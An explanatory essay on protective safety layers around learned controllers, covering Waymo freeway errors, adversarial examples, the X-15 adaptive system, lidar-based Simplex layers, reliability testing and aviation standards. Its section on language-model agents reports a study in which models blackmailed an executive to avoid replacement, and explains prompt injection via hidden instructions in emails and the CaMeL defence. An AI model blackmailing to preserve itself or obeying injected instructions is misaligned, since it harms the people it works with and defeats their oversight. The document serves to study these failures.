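Waymo attributed the May incidents to software that gave too much priority to avoiding other freeway hazards, failed to recognize the construction zone, or both. It is unclear from the recall report whether the error was in a trained network or in written rules. Ordinary software also has systematic faults, as on the first Ariane 5 flight, but an engineer who finds a faulty rule can work out where else it applies. After retraining a network, the engineer knows only that it now passes the tests, and has to guess which other arrangements of cones it still gets wrong. Waymo's June update was meant to improve recognition of construction zones, but by October its cars were entering closed lanes again.

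Waymo's cars nevertheless have a good safety record. *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026), from the insurer-funded research institute IIHS, covers about 50 million driverless miles between 2021 and 2024. The cars had 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes per mile than human drivers in the same places. The reduction was 76 percent in Phoenix but only 35 percent in San Francisco, so even this advantage depends on where the cars drive. Waymo's own analysis of more than 270 million miles through June 2026 found 82 percent fewer injury crashes.

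Waymo did no driverless freeway driving during the period that IIHS studied (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026), so the 68 percent figure provides no evidence about freeway closures. A car can also be much safer than a person on average and still make a mistake that few people would make. A regulator needs the average to decide whether to allow the cars, but a protective layer has to measure something that distinguishes the situations behind that average, so its builder needs a list of them.

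A non-learned layer helps if such a measurement exists. Waymo's interim remedy in November was a rule that keeps the cars off freeways altogether. This layer prevents every freeway error, but passengers lose freeway service. The June remedy included better advance information about planned closures, which helps only if someone has recorded the closure. A layer that checked for collisions might have done nothing, since a car can drive some distance down a closed lane without coming near anything solid.

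Identical software is also easier to update across a fleet than hardware. Waymo updated its whole fleet in two weeks in June, whereas an army that redesigns a rotor part has to make thousands of new ones and fit them by hand.

### Searching for the bad input

The formula for Waymo's errors assumes that difficult situations arise by chance. But someone who wants a controller to fail can search for them, and they are surprisingly easy to find for neural networks.

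Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy explained why in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2015). Imagine a very simple network that multiplies each of *N* pixels by a weight of size *w*, positive or negative, and adds up the results. Now change every pixel by a tiny amount *ε*. If the changes are random, most of them cancel, and the total typically shifts by about

*εw*√*N*

If an attacker chooses the direction of each change to match the sign of its weight, they all add up, and the total shifts by

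*εwN*

The attacker's version is √*N* times stronger, or a thousand times for an image of a million pixels, although both images look the same to a person. A network can therefore withstand random noise in every test and still fail when an attacker chooses the noise. Real networks are more complicated than a weighted sum, but Goodfellow and colleagues argued that they behave enough like one for the effect to appear.

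*One pixel attack for fooling deep neural networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2019) showed that altering one pixel in each image could change a network's answer on roughly two thirds of a set of small test photographs.

Go provides an example involving a program that chooses actions. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) describes an opponent trained specifically to defeat KataGo, a program that plays better than any human. The opponent won more than 97 percent of its games. It did not play Go well, but it led KataGo into positions where KataGo blundered, and human experts could learn to do the same. KataGo's excellent record against ordinary opponents had not revealed this weakness. A follow-up study in 2024 tried three defences. Some stopped the known attack, but none withstood a new opponent trained against the defended program.

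A bullet is a much more limited threat than an attacker who can choose a controller's inputs. It has a fixed amount of energy, gets through only so much metal, and damages what lies along its path. A gunner on the ground can rarely choose which control rod to hit on a moving helicopter, so it makes sense to calculate vulnerable area by averaging over the whole silhouette. Averaging over a controller's inputs is meaningless when an attacker can choose them. If one input in a million makes a controller fail, random inputs will cause a failure about once in a million, but an attacker who finds that input and can present it to the sensors can cause a failure every time, in every copy of the controller. Enemies also change their weapons, as the losses to grenades and missiles showed, but they still have to hit each helicopter separately.

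Physics also limits attackers of neural networks if they have to work through a camera. A pattern on a road sign, for example, must still fool the network as distance, angle and light change. In *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification* (2018), Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues put a few stickers on a stop sign and made a research network misread it in about 85 percent of the video frames from a moving car. The network did not come from a production vehicle, so the result shows that such attacks are possible but not how well they would work on a commercial car.

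A protective layer can be very effective here, because the Simplex argument allows for commands from an attacker and stickers do not affect a radar altimeter. The attacker's best target is therefore the layer's own sensors. Falsifying them might prevent an intervention that the aircraft needs or trigger one that it doesn't. Engineers could estimate *w*, the rate of wrongful interventions in the earlier calculation of whether a layer does more good than harm, from the equipment's faults, but an attacker can make it as high as they like. The search for shared causes therefore has to include anyone who could interfere with both the controller's sensors and the layer's.

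### Controllers that change after the check

An adaptive controller changes its own parameters in service, so a test describes the controller only as it was when tested. Aviation faced this problem long before neural networks were common.

The X-15 was a rocket-powered research aircraft whose control surfaces were powerful in dense air and almost useless at the edge of space. No single *gain*, the amount a surface moves for each degree of error, suited both. The third X-15, which had flown 64 times, had a Honeywell control system called the MH-96 that raised its own gain until the controls were on the verge of oscillating, then held it just below that point. Engineers had written the adjustment rule, so the system was adaptive but not learned.

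On 15 November 1967, an electrical disturbance from an onboard experiment degraded the aircraft's controls during the climb. Near the peak, at 266,000 feet, the nose drifted to one side. The pilot, Michael Adams, probably misread an instrument that could display either roll or sideslip, and steered further off course. The aircraft entered a spin at about five times the speed of sound.

The X-15 came out of the spin at about 118,000 feet, upside down and diving, but with enough height to recover. The MH-96 then began to swing the nose rapidly up and down. The system should have reduced its gain as the air grew denser, but the oscillation prevented this. Between 118,000 and 65,000 feet, the pressure of the airflow on the control surfaces rose roughly eightfold, as calculated from the standard atmosphere and the aircraft's speed. A gain that was right at the start of the dive would therefore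 have been about eight times too high at the end. The aircraft broke up near 65,000 feet, and Adams died.

The investigators blamed distraction, the misread instrument and possible vertigo for the loss of control, so the adaptive system was not the only cause of the accident. But it prevented a recovery that might have been possible, and its 64 earlier flights had not included a dive out of a hypersonic spin. A fixed ceiling on the gain for each range of air pressure would have addressed this failure, though nobody knows whether it would have saved an aircraft that was already diving upside down.

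Almost forty years later, NASA flew a modified F-15 fighter with a neural network that learned in flight. The network added corrections to the normal control laws to help the pilot cope with damage. Bosworth and Williams-Hayes (2007) describe a test in which engineers simulated a jammed stabilator, one half of the F-15's horizontal tail. Pilots then flew in formation with the network on and off. With it on, the aircraft generally responded better in pitch but tended to rock from side to side as the pilot's corrections and the aircraft's response reinforced each other.

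Because the network could be wrong, NASA limited the size and speed of its corrections before they reached the flight controls, and the aircraft could return to its conventional control laws. This protective layer around a changing controller let NASA find the rolling problem without losing the aircraft. But such limits block only corrections that are too large or too fast, so a moderate correction that makes the aircraft harder to fly still gets through.

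A safety layer that checks every command needs no information about what the controller has learned, so in principle adaptation does not weaken the layer, but two complications can.

The first is that engineers often want adaptation because the vehicle may change, and such a change can also affect how well the backup works. For example, the monitor on the unmanned aircraft with the 100-metre floor acts at 150 metres when the aircraft is descending at 20 metres per second. If damage to the tail halves the backup's upward acceleration, the aircraft loses 90 metres before it stops descending and ends up at 60 metres, below the floor. The adaptive controller might have coped with the damage, but the layer hands control to a backup designed for an intact aircraft. Engineers can either calculate the recoverable set for a damaged vehicle, which means wider margins on every flight, or give the layer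 its own way to detect that the vehicle has changed.

An intervention by the safety layer can also leave an adaptive controller performing worse when it regains control. Many adaptive controllers learn from the difference between the response they predict and the one they measure. While the backup is flying, the aircraft does not respond to the adaptive controller's commands, so the controller may keep adjusting itself to correct an error that does not exist. The remedy is to stop the learning whenever the layer intervenes and to check the controller's settings before returning control to it.

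Retraining causes the same problem more slowly. When a fleet gets new software every few weeks, the operator's published crash record always comes at least partly from older versions.

### Seeing the obstacle without the network

No instrument detects a pedestrian as directly as an altimeter measures height. If the monitor gets its list of obstacles from the learned controller's own vision, it will miss every pedestrian the controller misses, so even a fully verified backup may never start.

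One answer is to give the layer an easier question. To avoid a collision, a car has to know that something is in front of it but not what the thing is. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, build on an earlier system called Perception Simplex that uses this idea. Its safety layer groups laser returns into objects by geometry alone, with no training. The method is simple enough for the designers to prove when it must work. It detects an obstacle of height *y* at distance *x* whenever

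*y* ≥ *kx* + *b*

The constants *k* and *b* depend on the lidar and the settings. A taller object can be detected from further away. The car must be able to stop within the detection distance, so the formula implies a speed limit. The table uses invented values: *k* is 0.01, *b* is 0.2 metres, the layer takes half a second to react, and the car brakes at 6 metres per second squared.

| Height of the obstacle | Guaranteed detection within | Highest safe speed |
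|---|---|---|
| 0.3 m | 10 m | 30 km/h |
| 0.4 m | 20 m | 46 km/h |
| 0.6 m | 40 m | 69 km/h |

The designers have to decide how small an obstacle the car may ignore. With these values, anything lower than 0.2 metres has no guarantee at any speed.

Perception Simplex has no lane information, so it stops for a parked car in the next lane just as it does for one straight ahead. Synergistic Simplex adds two links to make it less cautious. In the first, the safety layer sends the learned planner the obstacle it missed and requests a new plan. The layer checks that plan and stops the car only if it is also unsafe. This keeps the guarantee intact because the car still follows only plans that pass the check.

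The second link is more controversial because it lets the safety layer use a neural network's output. The layer uses the network's lane detector to determine which lane an obstacle is in. The car brakes for obstacles in its own lane, eases off the throttle for those in the next lane, and ignores the rest. Bansal and colleagues prove that the layer must not use anything the network's obstacle detector also depends on, because one error could then disable both the layer and the detector. They allow the layer to use outputs that neither feed the obstacle detector nor come from it.

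Their proof still holds when only the obstacle detector fails. If lane detection also fails, borrowing from the network weakens the layer. Let *f*₁ be the probability that a lane error alone leads to danger, *f*₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and *f*₃ the probability that a lane error causes an error in the layer. The last column uses invented values of 0.2, 0.8 and 0.5.

| When both detectors fail | Probability of danger | Example |
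|---|---|---|
| No layer | *f*₁ + *f*₂ − *f*₁*f*₂ | 84% |
| Perception Simplex | *f*₁ | 20% |
| Synergistic Simplex | *f*₁ + *f*₂*f*₃ − *f*₁*f*₂*f*₃ | 52% |

Bansal and colleagues call the extra risk marginal because a car that cannot find its lane is in danger anyway. They compare assuming that lane detection works to the usual assumption that the brakes work. This comparison is weaker than it looks because brakes and obstacle detectors seldom fail for the same reason, whereas in their experiments one network produced both the lanes and the obstacles from the same camera and lidar. Their definition of independence covers only whether one output feeds the other, not whether low sun or heavy rain would spoil both.

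They tested the layer in a driving simulator by making the network miss a stationary obstacle, with ten runs for each combination.

| | Runs with a collision, obstacle in the car's lane | Routes completed, obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| Perception Simplex | 0 of 10 | 1 of 10 |
| Synergistic Simplex, lane link only | 0 of 10 | 7 of 10 |

The lane link removed most of the needless stops without causing a collision. The researchers tested the other link in a different simulator, with a planner that could accept corrections. There, the car completed 29 of 39 runs instead of stopping for the obstacle. They have not yet run both links in one vehicle.

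All the driving simulator runs took place in clear daylight without traffic, and the researchers assumed that lane detection was correct, so they did not test the weakness in the last table. The proof also assumes working sensors and stationary obstacles. It extends to obstacles moving away from the car, but not to a pedestrian who steps into the road. Bansal and colleagues regard crossing traffic as an open problem.

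Even so, this is progress on independence, because the layer can detect one limited danger, a stationary object above a certain size, on its own. It would probably not have kept Waymo's cars out of closed lanes, because a detector that looks only for solid objects treats the gap between two cones as open space, even though a driver would understand the line of cones to mean "do not enter."

Some designers would therefore have a network turn the scene into a description, such as a list of objects with positions and types, and apply strict rules to that description. Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, favour explicit descriptions because engineers can test and reason about them. They also warn that perception errors carry over into the description, so a rule about pedestrians cannot protect someone the network has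 listed as a signpost. They recommend that each entry include its evidence and uncertainty, and that the network report "unknown" when conditions fall outside those it was designed for. The safety layer can then slow the car down when the description is uncertain, but it still has no defence against errors that the network reports with high confidence.

### Harm that no instrument measures

A *language-model agent* is a language model that acts through software tools. It might read a company's email, edit its files and pay its bills. It is often impossible to write down what the unsafe states are for such an agent, whereas the previous difficulty was measuring whether the system was near one. For example, the same sentence in an email can be a friendly reminder or a threat, depending on who sends it and what the sender and recipient know.

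Engineers can still put a layer of fixed rules between the agent and its tools. The rules might let the agent read one folder but delete nothing, and pay only listed suppliers, up to 100 dollars at a time and 500 dollars a day. If every payment has to pass through the layer and the layer's code is correct, the daily limit is as firm a guarantee as a minimum height for an aircraft, and the agent cannot exceed it whatever text it reads or writes.

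Fred Schneider's *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000) shows that a monitor that watches a program and can stop it can enforce only rules whose violation shows in the program's actions so far. Such a monitor can enforce the spending limit. It cannot enforce "Answer every customer eventually", because there is never a moment when the agent has definitely broken that rule. It also cannot enforce "Reveal nothing about salaries", because it would have to know whether the agent would have written something different if the salaries had been different.

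Tracking where data comes from avoids part of this problem. It also addresses *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in a web page or an email and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) presents a system called CaMeL that uses this approach.

1. One language model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out.
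2. A second model reads the untrusted emails and web pages. It can extract an address or a date, but it has no tools.
3. An ordinary, non-learned interpreter runs the program. It keeps a record of where each piece of data came from and who may see it, and checks the rules before every action.

An instruction hidden in an email cannot add a step to the program, because the model that wrote the program did not receive the email as input. The interpreter can also block a confidential file from being sent to an address that came from an untrusted page. On AgentDojo, a set of test tasks for agents, CaMeL completed 77 percent of tasks, compared with 84 percent for an undefended system. The performance loss is modest, but someone also has to write and maintain the rules.

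CaMeL cannot stop an email from misleading the second model into writing a false summary. The rules let the agent show that summary because the user asked for one, and the user may then make a bad decision based on it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner et al., 2025) says it is unlikely that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees with current language models, and recommends agents restricted to particular jobs.

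An agent can also cause harm through permitted actions without any attacker. *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch et al., 2025) gave models from several companies access to email at a fictional firm. In one scenario, the model learned that an executive planned to replace it and was having an affair. Claude Opus 4 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each tried to blackmail him in 96 percent of runs. The researchers deliberately left the models few other ways to avoid replacement, and those models are now old, so the figure does not predict how often a current agent would do this at work. The result still shows the limits of permission rules, because writing to colleagues was part of the agent's job and a rule about recipients or attachments would have let the message through.

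To block such a message, the layer has to interpret it, and the obvious tool for that is another language model. The second model may catch many threats, but nobody can verify it the way they can verify a spending limit, and it may misjudge the same messages as the first. A capable controller may also exploit gaps in a layer, even if nobody intended it to.

Fixed rules are most useful for actions that are easy to recognize and hard to undo, such as deleting records, moving money or publishing a document. A company can forbid these or require a person to approve them. The company then knows the most the agent can spend or delete, but not how much damage the agent can do with words.

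### A proof that covers every command

The Simplex argument for run-time assurance is a good answer to much of this. It makes no assumption about the learned controller, so it covers bad commands caused by an unfamiliar input, an attacker or a network that changed itself during the flight.

Unlike the Black Hawk's engineers, who had to estimate how likely a bullet was to disable each part, the designers of a safety layer with a valid proof don't need to estimate the network's error rate to ensure safety. A hidden weakness like the Go program's would be harmless if the layer blocked every dangerous move. The operator will still want an estimate of the error rate to know how often the backup will interrupt the mission.

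The proof covers every command, but it takes the vehicle, the measurements and the list of unsafe states as given. For an aircraft that has to stay above a certain height, these assumptions are modest, and engineers can test them with an altimeter and some flights. For a car among pedestrians, measuring the situation is a large part of driving, so the safety layer has to solve some of the same problem as the network. For an agent that writes email, nobody has a complete list of unsafe states. The type of danger can therefore matter more than whether the controller is learned. A neural network whose only dangerous act is flying too low is easier to protect against than a conventional program that can send any message to anyone.

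The layer is also software, and a manufacturer will normally install the same version in every vehicle. A wrong braking constant would therefore affect the whole fleet, as Waymo's error in handling closed lanes did. Engineers are more likely to find such an error in a short, fixed program than in a large network, but adding more vehicles with the same layer would not protect against it.

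## Getting evidence that the layer works

A fault in a protective layer affects every vehicle that carries it, so its builders need strong evidence before they install it, and they have to decide what that evidence should show. The National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) notes that no system is dependable in all respects and under all conditions, so a useful claim has to be explicit. For example, the builders could claim that the layer will let the aircraft sink below 100 metres in no more than one rescue in 100,000, provided that the aircraft is undamaged and within its weight limits. That claim is specific enough to test, unlike the claim that the layer is safe.

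### How rarely the layer may fail

Suppose a learned controller needs rescuing once per 100 flight hours, and the target is at most one catastrophe per 10 million hours. The controller will need 100,000 rescues over those 10 million hours, and the layer may fail at most once.

If the layer fails with probability *p* on each demand, the chance that it gets through *n* independent demands without a failure is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For 95 percent confidence that *p* is below one in 100,000, engineers need about 3/*p* demands without a failure, or 300,000. At the natural rate of one demand per 100 flight hours, that takes 30 million flight hours, or 100 years for a fleet of 100 aircraft each flying 3,000 hours a year.

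A better controller reduces the number of demands but not the hours:

| The controller needs rescuing once per | The layer may fail once in | Demands needed without a failure | Flight hours at the natural rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 hours | 100,000 demands | 300,000 | 30 million |
| 1,000 hours | 10,000 demands | 30,000 | 30 million |
| 10,000 hours | 1,000 demands | 3,000 | 30 million |

Improving the controller makes testing easier only if the team can create situations in which the layer has to act, instead of waiting for them to occur. The controller's remaining errors may also be the hardest to recover from, so the team has to test the layer again on the new mix of errors.

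The 95 percent is the chance that the test rejects a layer whose failure rate is exactly one in 100,000 demands, not the chance that the layer meets the target. *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) contrasts this with Bayesian confidence, which starts from what engineers already believe about the failure rate and updates it with the results. Even a layer ten times better than the target has about a one in four chance of failing at least once in 300,000 demands. After one failure, the team needs about 474,000 demands in total if they leave the layer unchanged. If they fix the fault, the layer is a new program, and strictly speaking they should start the test again.

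The test demands also have to resemble those in service. Suppose ice covers an altimeter's air inlet in one rescue out of 1,000, and the layer fails every time this happens. If none of the tests include ice, the layer could pass all 300,000 and still fail in service 100 times as often as allowed.

The calculation so far gives the whole allowance to missed rescues, but the layer can also cause a crash by intervening wrongly. Suppose engineers reserve half the allowance for wrongful interventions, and one in 20 of these causes a crash. The layer may then intervene wrongly only once in a million hours, during which a monitor that makes 20 decisions a second makes 72 billion. Halving the allowance for missed rescues also doubles the number of demands to 600,000.

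### Why testing alone may not be enough

Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993) that testing cannot support figures like these for software. They considered a system with a one in a billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight. Engineers who ran 10,000 copies at once would wait an average of about 114 years for the first failure.

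Extrapolating from earlier bug fixes doesn't help enough. In one program that Butler and Finelli examined, the failure rate fell with each of the first six fixes, and the trend suggested that 23 fixes would be enough, but finding the 23rd bug would take about 340,000 years of testing.

With a second or third version of the program, the difficulty becomes measuring how often versions fail together. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no shared failures. If a team then assumed that the versions fail independently, it would underestimate the system's failure rate by a factor of about 300.

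Butler and Finelli make one exception, for systems that act rarely and that engineers can test much faster than real time. Testing a system that receives one input a month could reach their target in 16 days if each test took a tenth of a second. They set such cases aside because flight controls handle ten or more inputs a second.

A protective layer is partly an exception of this kind. Its monitor makes decisions constantly, but rescues are rare and a team can simulate them one after another. If each rescue takes 30 seconds to simulate, 100 computers can run 300,000 in about 25 hours. Checking for wrongful interventions requires 3 million simulated hours, which 1,000 computers running at ten times real speed would finish in less than two weeks. The result of a rescue is also easy to check, because the team only has to see whether the aircraft went below the floor.

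The simulator is then the weak point. *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* (Littlewood and Strigini, 2011) says that cheap computing has made very extensive simulated testing feasible, so doubts about the test equipment now matter more. If there is a 1 percent chance that the simulator hides a fault that makes the layer fail in one rescue in 1,000, that doubt alone adds an expected failure rate of one in 100,000, the entire allowance. Running more simulations does not reduce this doubt, but comparing the simulator with real flights can.

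### What other evidence can add

Engineers usually know more about a program than its test results. In an earlier paper, *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems* (1993), Littlewood and Strigini asked how much this extra knowledge helps. Someone who knows only that a system has run for 1,000 hours without failing should give it an even chance of running another 1,000 without failing. To claim a million hours on that evidence, they would need to have been almost convinced of the claim before the test began. A good development process also supports only a modest claim. If a company's last ten projects all met their reliability targets, a similar calculation gives the next one an 11 in 12 chance of meeting its target.

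The lowest failure rate that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system. A nuclear protection system with a few lines of code and no operating system, for example, is very different from air traffic control. Littlewood and Strigini made this point in 2011 in reply to some readers who had taken their 1993 paper to set a fixed limit, often one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands.

Littlewood and Rushby (2012), in *Reasoning About The Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, make use of that simplicity. They consider a complex main channel that will sometimes fail and a monitor simple enough that it may have no faults at all. For the system's failure rate they derive the bound

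failure rate ≤ *m* + *fq*

Here *m* is the rate of failures from anything the two channels share, *f* is the main channel's own failure rate, and *q* is the probability that the monitor contains a fault that could make it miss a failure. The formula multiplies two probabilities without assuming that the channels fail independently, because it treats a faulty monitor as if it missed every failure. For a protective layer, *q* would also have to include faults in the backup controller.

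If the controller needs rescuing every 100 hours, *q* can be no more than one in 100,000, even if the two sides share nothing. It is hard to see what evidence would justify being 99.999 percent sure that a program has no relevant fault. If the controller needs rescuing only every 10,000 hours, *q* can be one in 1,000, which Littlewood and Rushby call a relatively modest claim. The argument therefore works much better for a controller that rarely needs rescuing.

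Tests can make up some of the difference. Suppose reviewers are 99 percent sure that the layer has no fault, and 3,000 representative rescues without a failure lead them to think any fault would affect at most one rescue in 1,000. Their combined estimate is then at most one failure in 100,000 rescues. This takes 3,000 tests instead of 300,000, but it relies on a judgment that nobody can measure directly. Zhao, Littlewood and colleagues add in *Modelling the probability of failure on demand* that reviewers' beliefs about the two channels may still depend on each other. For example, a reviewer who has misunderstood the hazard may be too confident about both.

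### Why a few hundred shots could teach so much

The Army and Navy fired only 144 shots to test the UH-60M and its naval relatives, though they also had earlier tests and combat records. Engineers can learn a lot about a helicopter from a few hundred results because each shot is also evidence about similar shots. A bullet that passes a centimetre to one side of an earlier one usually does much the same damage, and a heavier bullet usually does more.

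The smoothness has limits, because fuel vapour either ignites or it doesn't, and a small change in a shot's direction can put a second pipe in its path. But engineers can often tell from the drawings where such jumps are likely and aim test shots there. Evidence from one aircraft sometimes applies to another. According to the Joint Aircraft Survivability Program Office, the evaluators used cockpit tests from the CH-47F Chinook because its seats, cockpit components and surrounding structure were similar to the Black Hawk's.

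Littlewood and Strigini explain that engineers can trust an overbuilt structure under ordinary loads because its behaviour is continuous and they know what stresses it. Software usually lacks both properties. The Ariane 5 conversion, for example, would have worked at 32,767 and failed at 32,768. There is also no convincing measure of how similar two programs are.

Engineers can use flight tests to evaluate the physical side of a protective layer, which behaves more like the helicopter, but they need other methods for the layer's program. How quickly the backup can stop a descent changes gradually with speed, weight and air density. Tests at several combinations of these can give good estimates for the combinations in between, and engineers can add a margin for the remaining uncertainty. A few hundred well-chosen flights might be enough.

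### Making the system fail on purpose

*Fault injection* means deliberately causing a fault and watching how the system responds. It is the closest equivalent to shooting at the helicopter, because engineers don't have to wait for a rare failure.

The team can replace the learned controller with a program that tries to crash the aircraft. Random commands are a weak test because climbs and descents tend to cancel out. The program can instead search through many sequences of commands, keep those that bring the aircraft closest to the floor, and vary them. The safety argument for the layer covers every possible command, so one sequence that breaks the limit disproves it. Finding no such sequence is encouraging, but it doesn't give a failure rate, because the search doesn't sample commands as they occur in service. To estimate that rate, the team also needs tests with representative commands.

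The most dangerous sensor errors are often moderate ones. Suppose a monitor averages two altimeters and rejects them if they differ by more than 10 metres. An error of 50 metres in one altimeter triggers the check, but an error of 9.9 metres passes and shifts the average by almost 5 metres. Engineers should therefore inject errors just below the limit, let them grow slowly, and confirm that the safety margin covers them.

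Engineers can also check their tests by planting faults in copies of the layer, such as reversing a comparison or halving the assumed delay. If the tests miss ten of 100 planted faults, they probably miss real ones as well. Zheng and colleagues recommend using test results to set the monitor's thresholds and giving any counterexamples to the people who write the proofs.

Tests of the whole system are necessary because parts that work separately can stop each other from working. Littlewood and Rushby describe an Airbus A340 that lost power in two engines over Europe in February 2005, although its other tanks held plenty of fuel. Two computers controlled the fuel pumps, and the one rated healthier could not send its commands. A separate device detected the low fuel, but the warning computer ignored its signal unless both control computers had failed. A test that blocked the healthier computer's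 commands without making it appear faulty could have revealed both problems.

A full test of a protective layer includes the real actuators, the real power supply and the return of control afterwards. The team can start in simulation, then connect the real computers to simulated sensors, and finish in flight, using an artificial floor above the ground so that the aircraft does not crash if the layer fails to save it.

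### Proving the program correct

*Formal verification* is a mathematical proof that a program satisfies a written specification. Another program, the proof checker, can confirm every step. A proof can cover every combination of height and descent rate that the specification allows, including those that 300,000 tests would miss. For example, it could show that the monitor always switches to the backup when the predicted state is outside the recoverable set, and that no calculation produces a number too large to store.

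Designers have to plan for formal verification from the start. Johnson and Butler warn in *Design for Validation* that it is practical only if the design suits it. The monitor is a good candidate because it is small. Littlewood and Rushby note that software can also generate a monitor automatically from a formal statement of the rule it has to enforce.

Like the Simplex argument, such a proof takes the list of dangers, the sensors and the strength of the backup as given. It also assumes that the program runs on time and that the compiler, processor and proof checker work correctly, unless other proofs cover them.

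American Airlines Flight 903 shows what can happen when the specification is wrong. In May 1997 the aircraft, an Airbus A300, was stalling repeatedly and rolling rapidly. A monitor treated roll rates above 40 degrees per second as impossible, so it registered a failed data connection and triggered a reset that blanked the pilots' main displays for a while as they tried to recover. The monitor did exactly what its designers required, as Littlewood and Rushby point out, so a proof would have confirmed that it met its specification.

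Such proofs have taken a lot of work. Verifying seL4, an operating system kernel of about 8,700 lines, took 20 person-years, or roughly half a working day per line. At that rate, a layer of a thousand lines would take a little over two person-years, which an aircraft programme could probably staff.

The seL4 team proved that the kernel meets its specification. Engineers can save effort by proving a narrower property, such as the absence of memory errors, but a monitor free of memory errors can still switch too late.

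AI models may make proofs easier to produce. Zheng and colleagues want these models to work as assistants, with independent checks on their output wherever engineers can formally specify what counts as correct. A proof checker can catch mistakes in an AI-written proof, but it can't detect a hazard that the specification omits, so people who understand the aircraft have to read the specification themselves.

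It would also help to know how often a "proved" property turns out to be false in practice. Littlewood and Strigini wrote in 2011 that verification tools and engineers' experience with them had improved, but complained that nobody collected figures on this.

### What regulators and standards accept

Aviation authorities approve ordinary flight software mainly under DO-178C, a 2011 standard that grades software from Level A, where an error could be catastrophic, to Level E, where an error has no effect on safety. Level A software must meet 71 objectives, such as tracing code to requirements and testing every decision in the code, while Level D software must meet 26. A supplement, DO-333, allows formal proofs to replace some of the testing.

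DO-178C requires evidence about how engineers developed and checked the software, not a measured failure rate. *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* quotes the standard's explanation that available methods of predicting reliability "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed." IEC 61508, a general industrial safety standard, highly recommends statistical testing at its most demanding level, but acknowledges that very high reliability is hard to show that way. Littlewood and Strigini object to using the difficulty of measurement as a reason to leave out a reliability figure. They think assessors should report low confidence if that is all the evidence supports.

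Builders of a protective layer can use DO-178C without changes because the layer is conventional software. The standard suits neural networks poorly, since nobody can trace one of a network's millions of parameters to a requirement. ASTM F3269, the run-time assurance standard, covers systems that combine the two, first for unmanned aircraft in 2017 and for aircraft in general since 2021. It gives designers a recognized architecture, but they still have to show that their own monitor and backup are good enough.

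Rules for the learned part are less settled. The FAA's *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) separates systems that stop learning before service from those that continue to learn in service, which need continuing checks. The roadmap is a plan, not a set of certification requirements. *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, a US government report from June 2026, still describes uncertainty about how to certify machine learning with confidence.

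The European regulator, EASA, has proposed detailed specifications for trustworthy AI in aviation in response to the EU's AI Act. It published the proposal on 10 November 2025, according to the Czech Civil Aviation Authority's *Uveřejnění EASA NPA 2025-07* (2025). EASA planned a second proposal in 2026 to apply this general framework to each area of aviation, Bailey reports in *EASA opens first artificial intelligence consultation* (2025). In a 2026 paper for the UN's aviation agency, EASA distinguishes AI that assists people (Level 1), AI that acts under human oversight (Level 2) and AI that operates with little or no human intervention in real time (Level 3). EASA's 2024 guidance covers only Levels 1 and 2, but a learned controller on an aircraft without a remote pilot would probably be Level 3.

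Since 2019, an industry committee has been writing a joint standard for machine learning, called ED-324 in Europe and ARP6983 in the United States. EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025) invited comments on a draft in August 2025, and SAE International and EUROCAE (2025) aimed to publish the standard in June 2026. In November 2026, Grosvenor and colleagues still described it as in development. EUROCAE also plans a separate report, due in June 2027, on what the standard lacks for reinforcement learning, in which a controller learns by trial and error. The first edition is therefore unlikely to cover everything a team with such a controller needs.

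### Whether the learned part can meet a lower standard

In aviation, developing one part rigorously can already reduce the demands on another. Under ARP4754, SAE's guideline for aircraft systems, if a catastrophe can occur only when two independent functions both go wrong, designers may develop one function to Level A and the other to Level C, or both to Level B. They have to show that the functions are independent in what they do and in how the teams developed them.

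With a Level A layer, a learned controller might therefore need only Level C. Level C is still demanding, because DO-178C sets 62 objectives for it, and many of them depend on written requirements that a network doesn't have. Supporters of run-time assurance often want to require even less of the controller. They argue that the layer keeps the aircraft safe whatever the controller commands, so effort spent on assuring the controller would do more good elsewhere.

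Halldale's *Navigating the Runway* reports that the European Cockpit Association (ECA), which represents pilots, objects to accepting less control or understanding of a system because it is called AI. The ECA also considers systems unsuitable if nobody can follow how they reach decisions. The objection to easier treatment for AI is strongest where the safety layer covers only some of the dangers. For example, a layer that protects a minimum height gives no reason to relax the checks on a controller that could also fly into another aircraft.

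If a poorly assured controller needs rescuing ten times as often as expected, catastrophes also become ten times as common, even if the layer is as reliable as its builders claimed. A lower standard for the learned controller is reasonable if the layer covers every catastrophic error the controller can make, the two are independent, and someone measures how often rescues occur, which can be done only in service.

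### What to log, and when to stop

*The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) describes a suitable log for a monitor in a driverless car. Ideally, the log records every decision to allow or intervene, along with the software version, the operating conditions and all the data needed to judge the decision later. For a protective layer on an aircraft, engineers should also record the command the layer blocked, the path it predicted and the smallest margin during the intervention.

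If the monitor allows a command and nothing else intervenes, analysts can check the later flight record to see whether allowing it was right. After an intervention, the record can't show what would have happened without it. For example, if a car brakes and doesn't crash, the braking may have prevented a crash or been unnecessary. Analysts have to simulate the outcome without the intervention, and the reliability of the result depends on the accuracy of their model.

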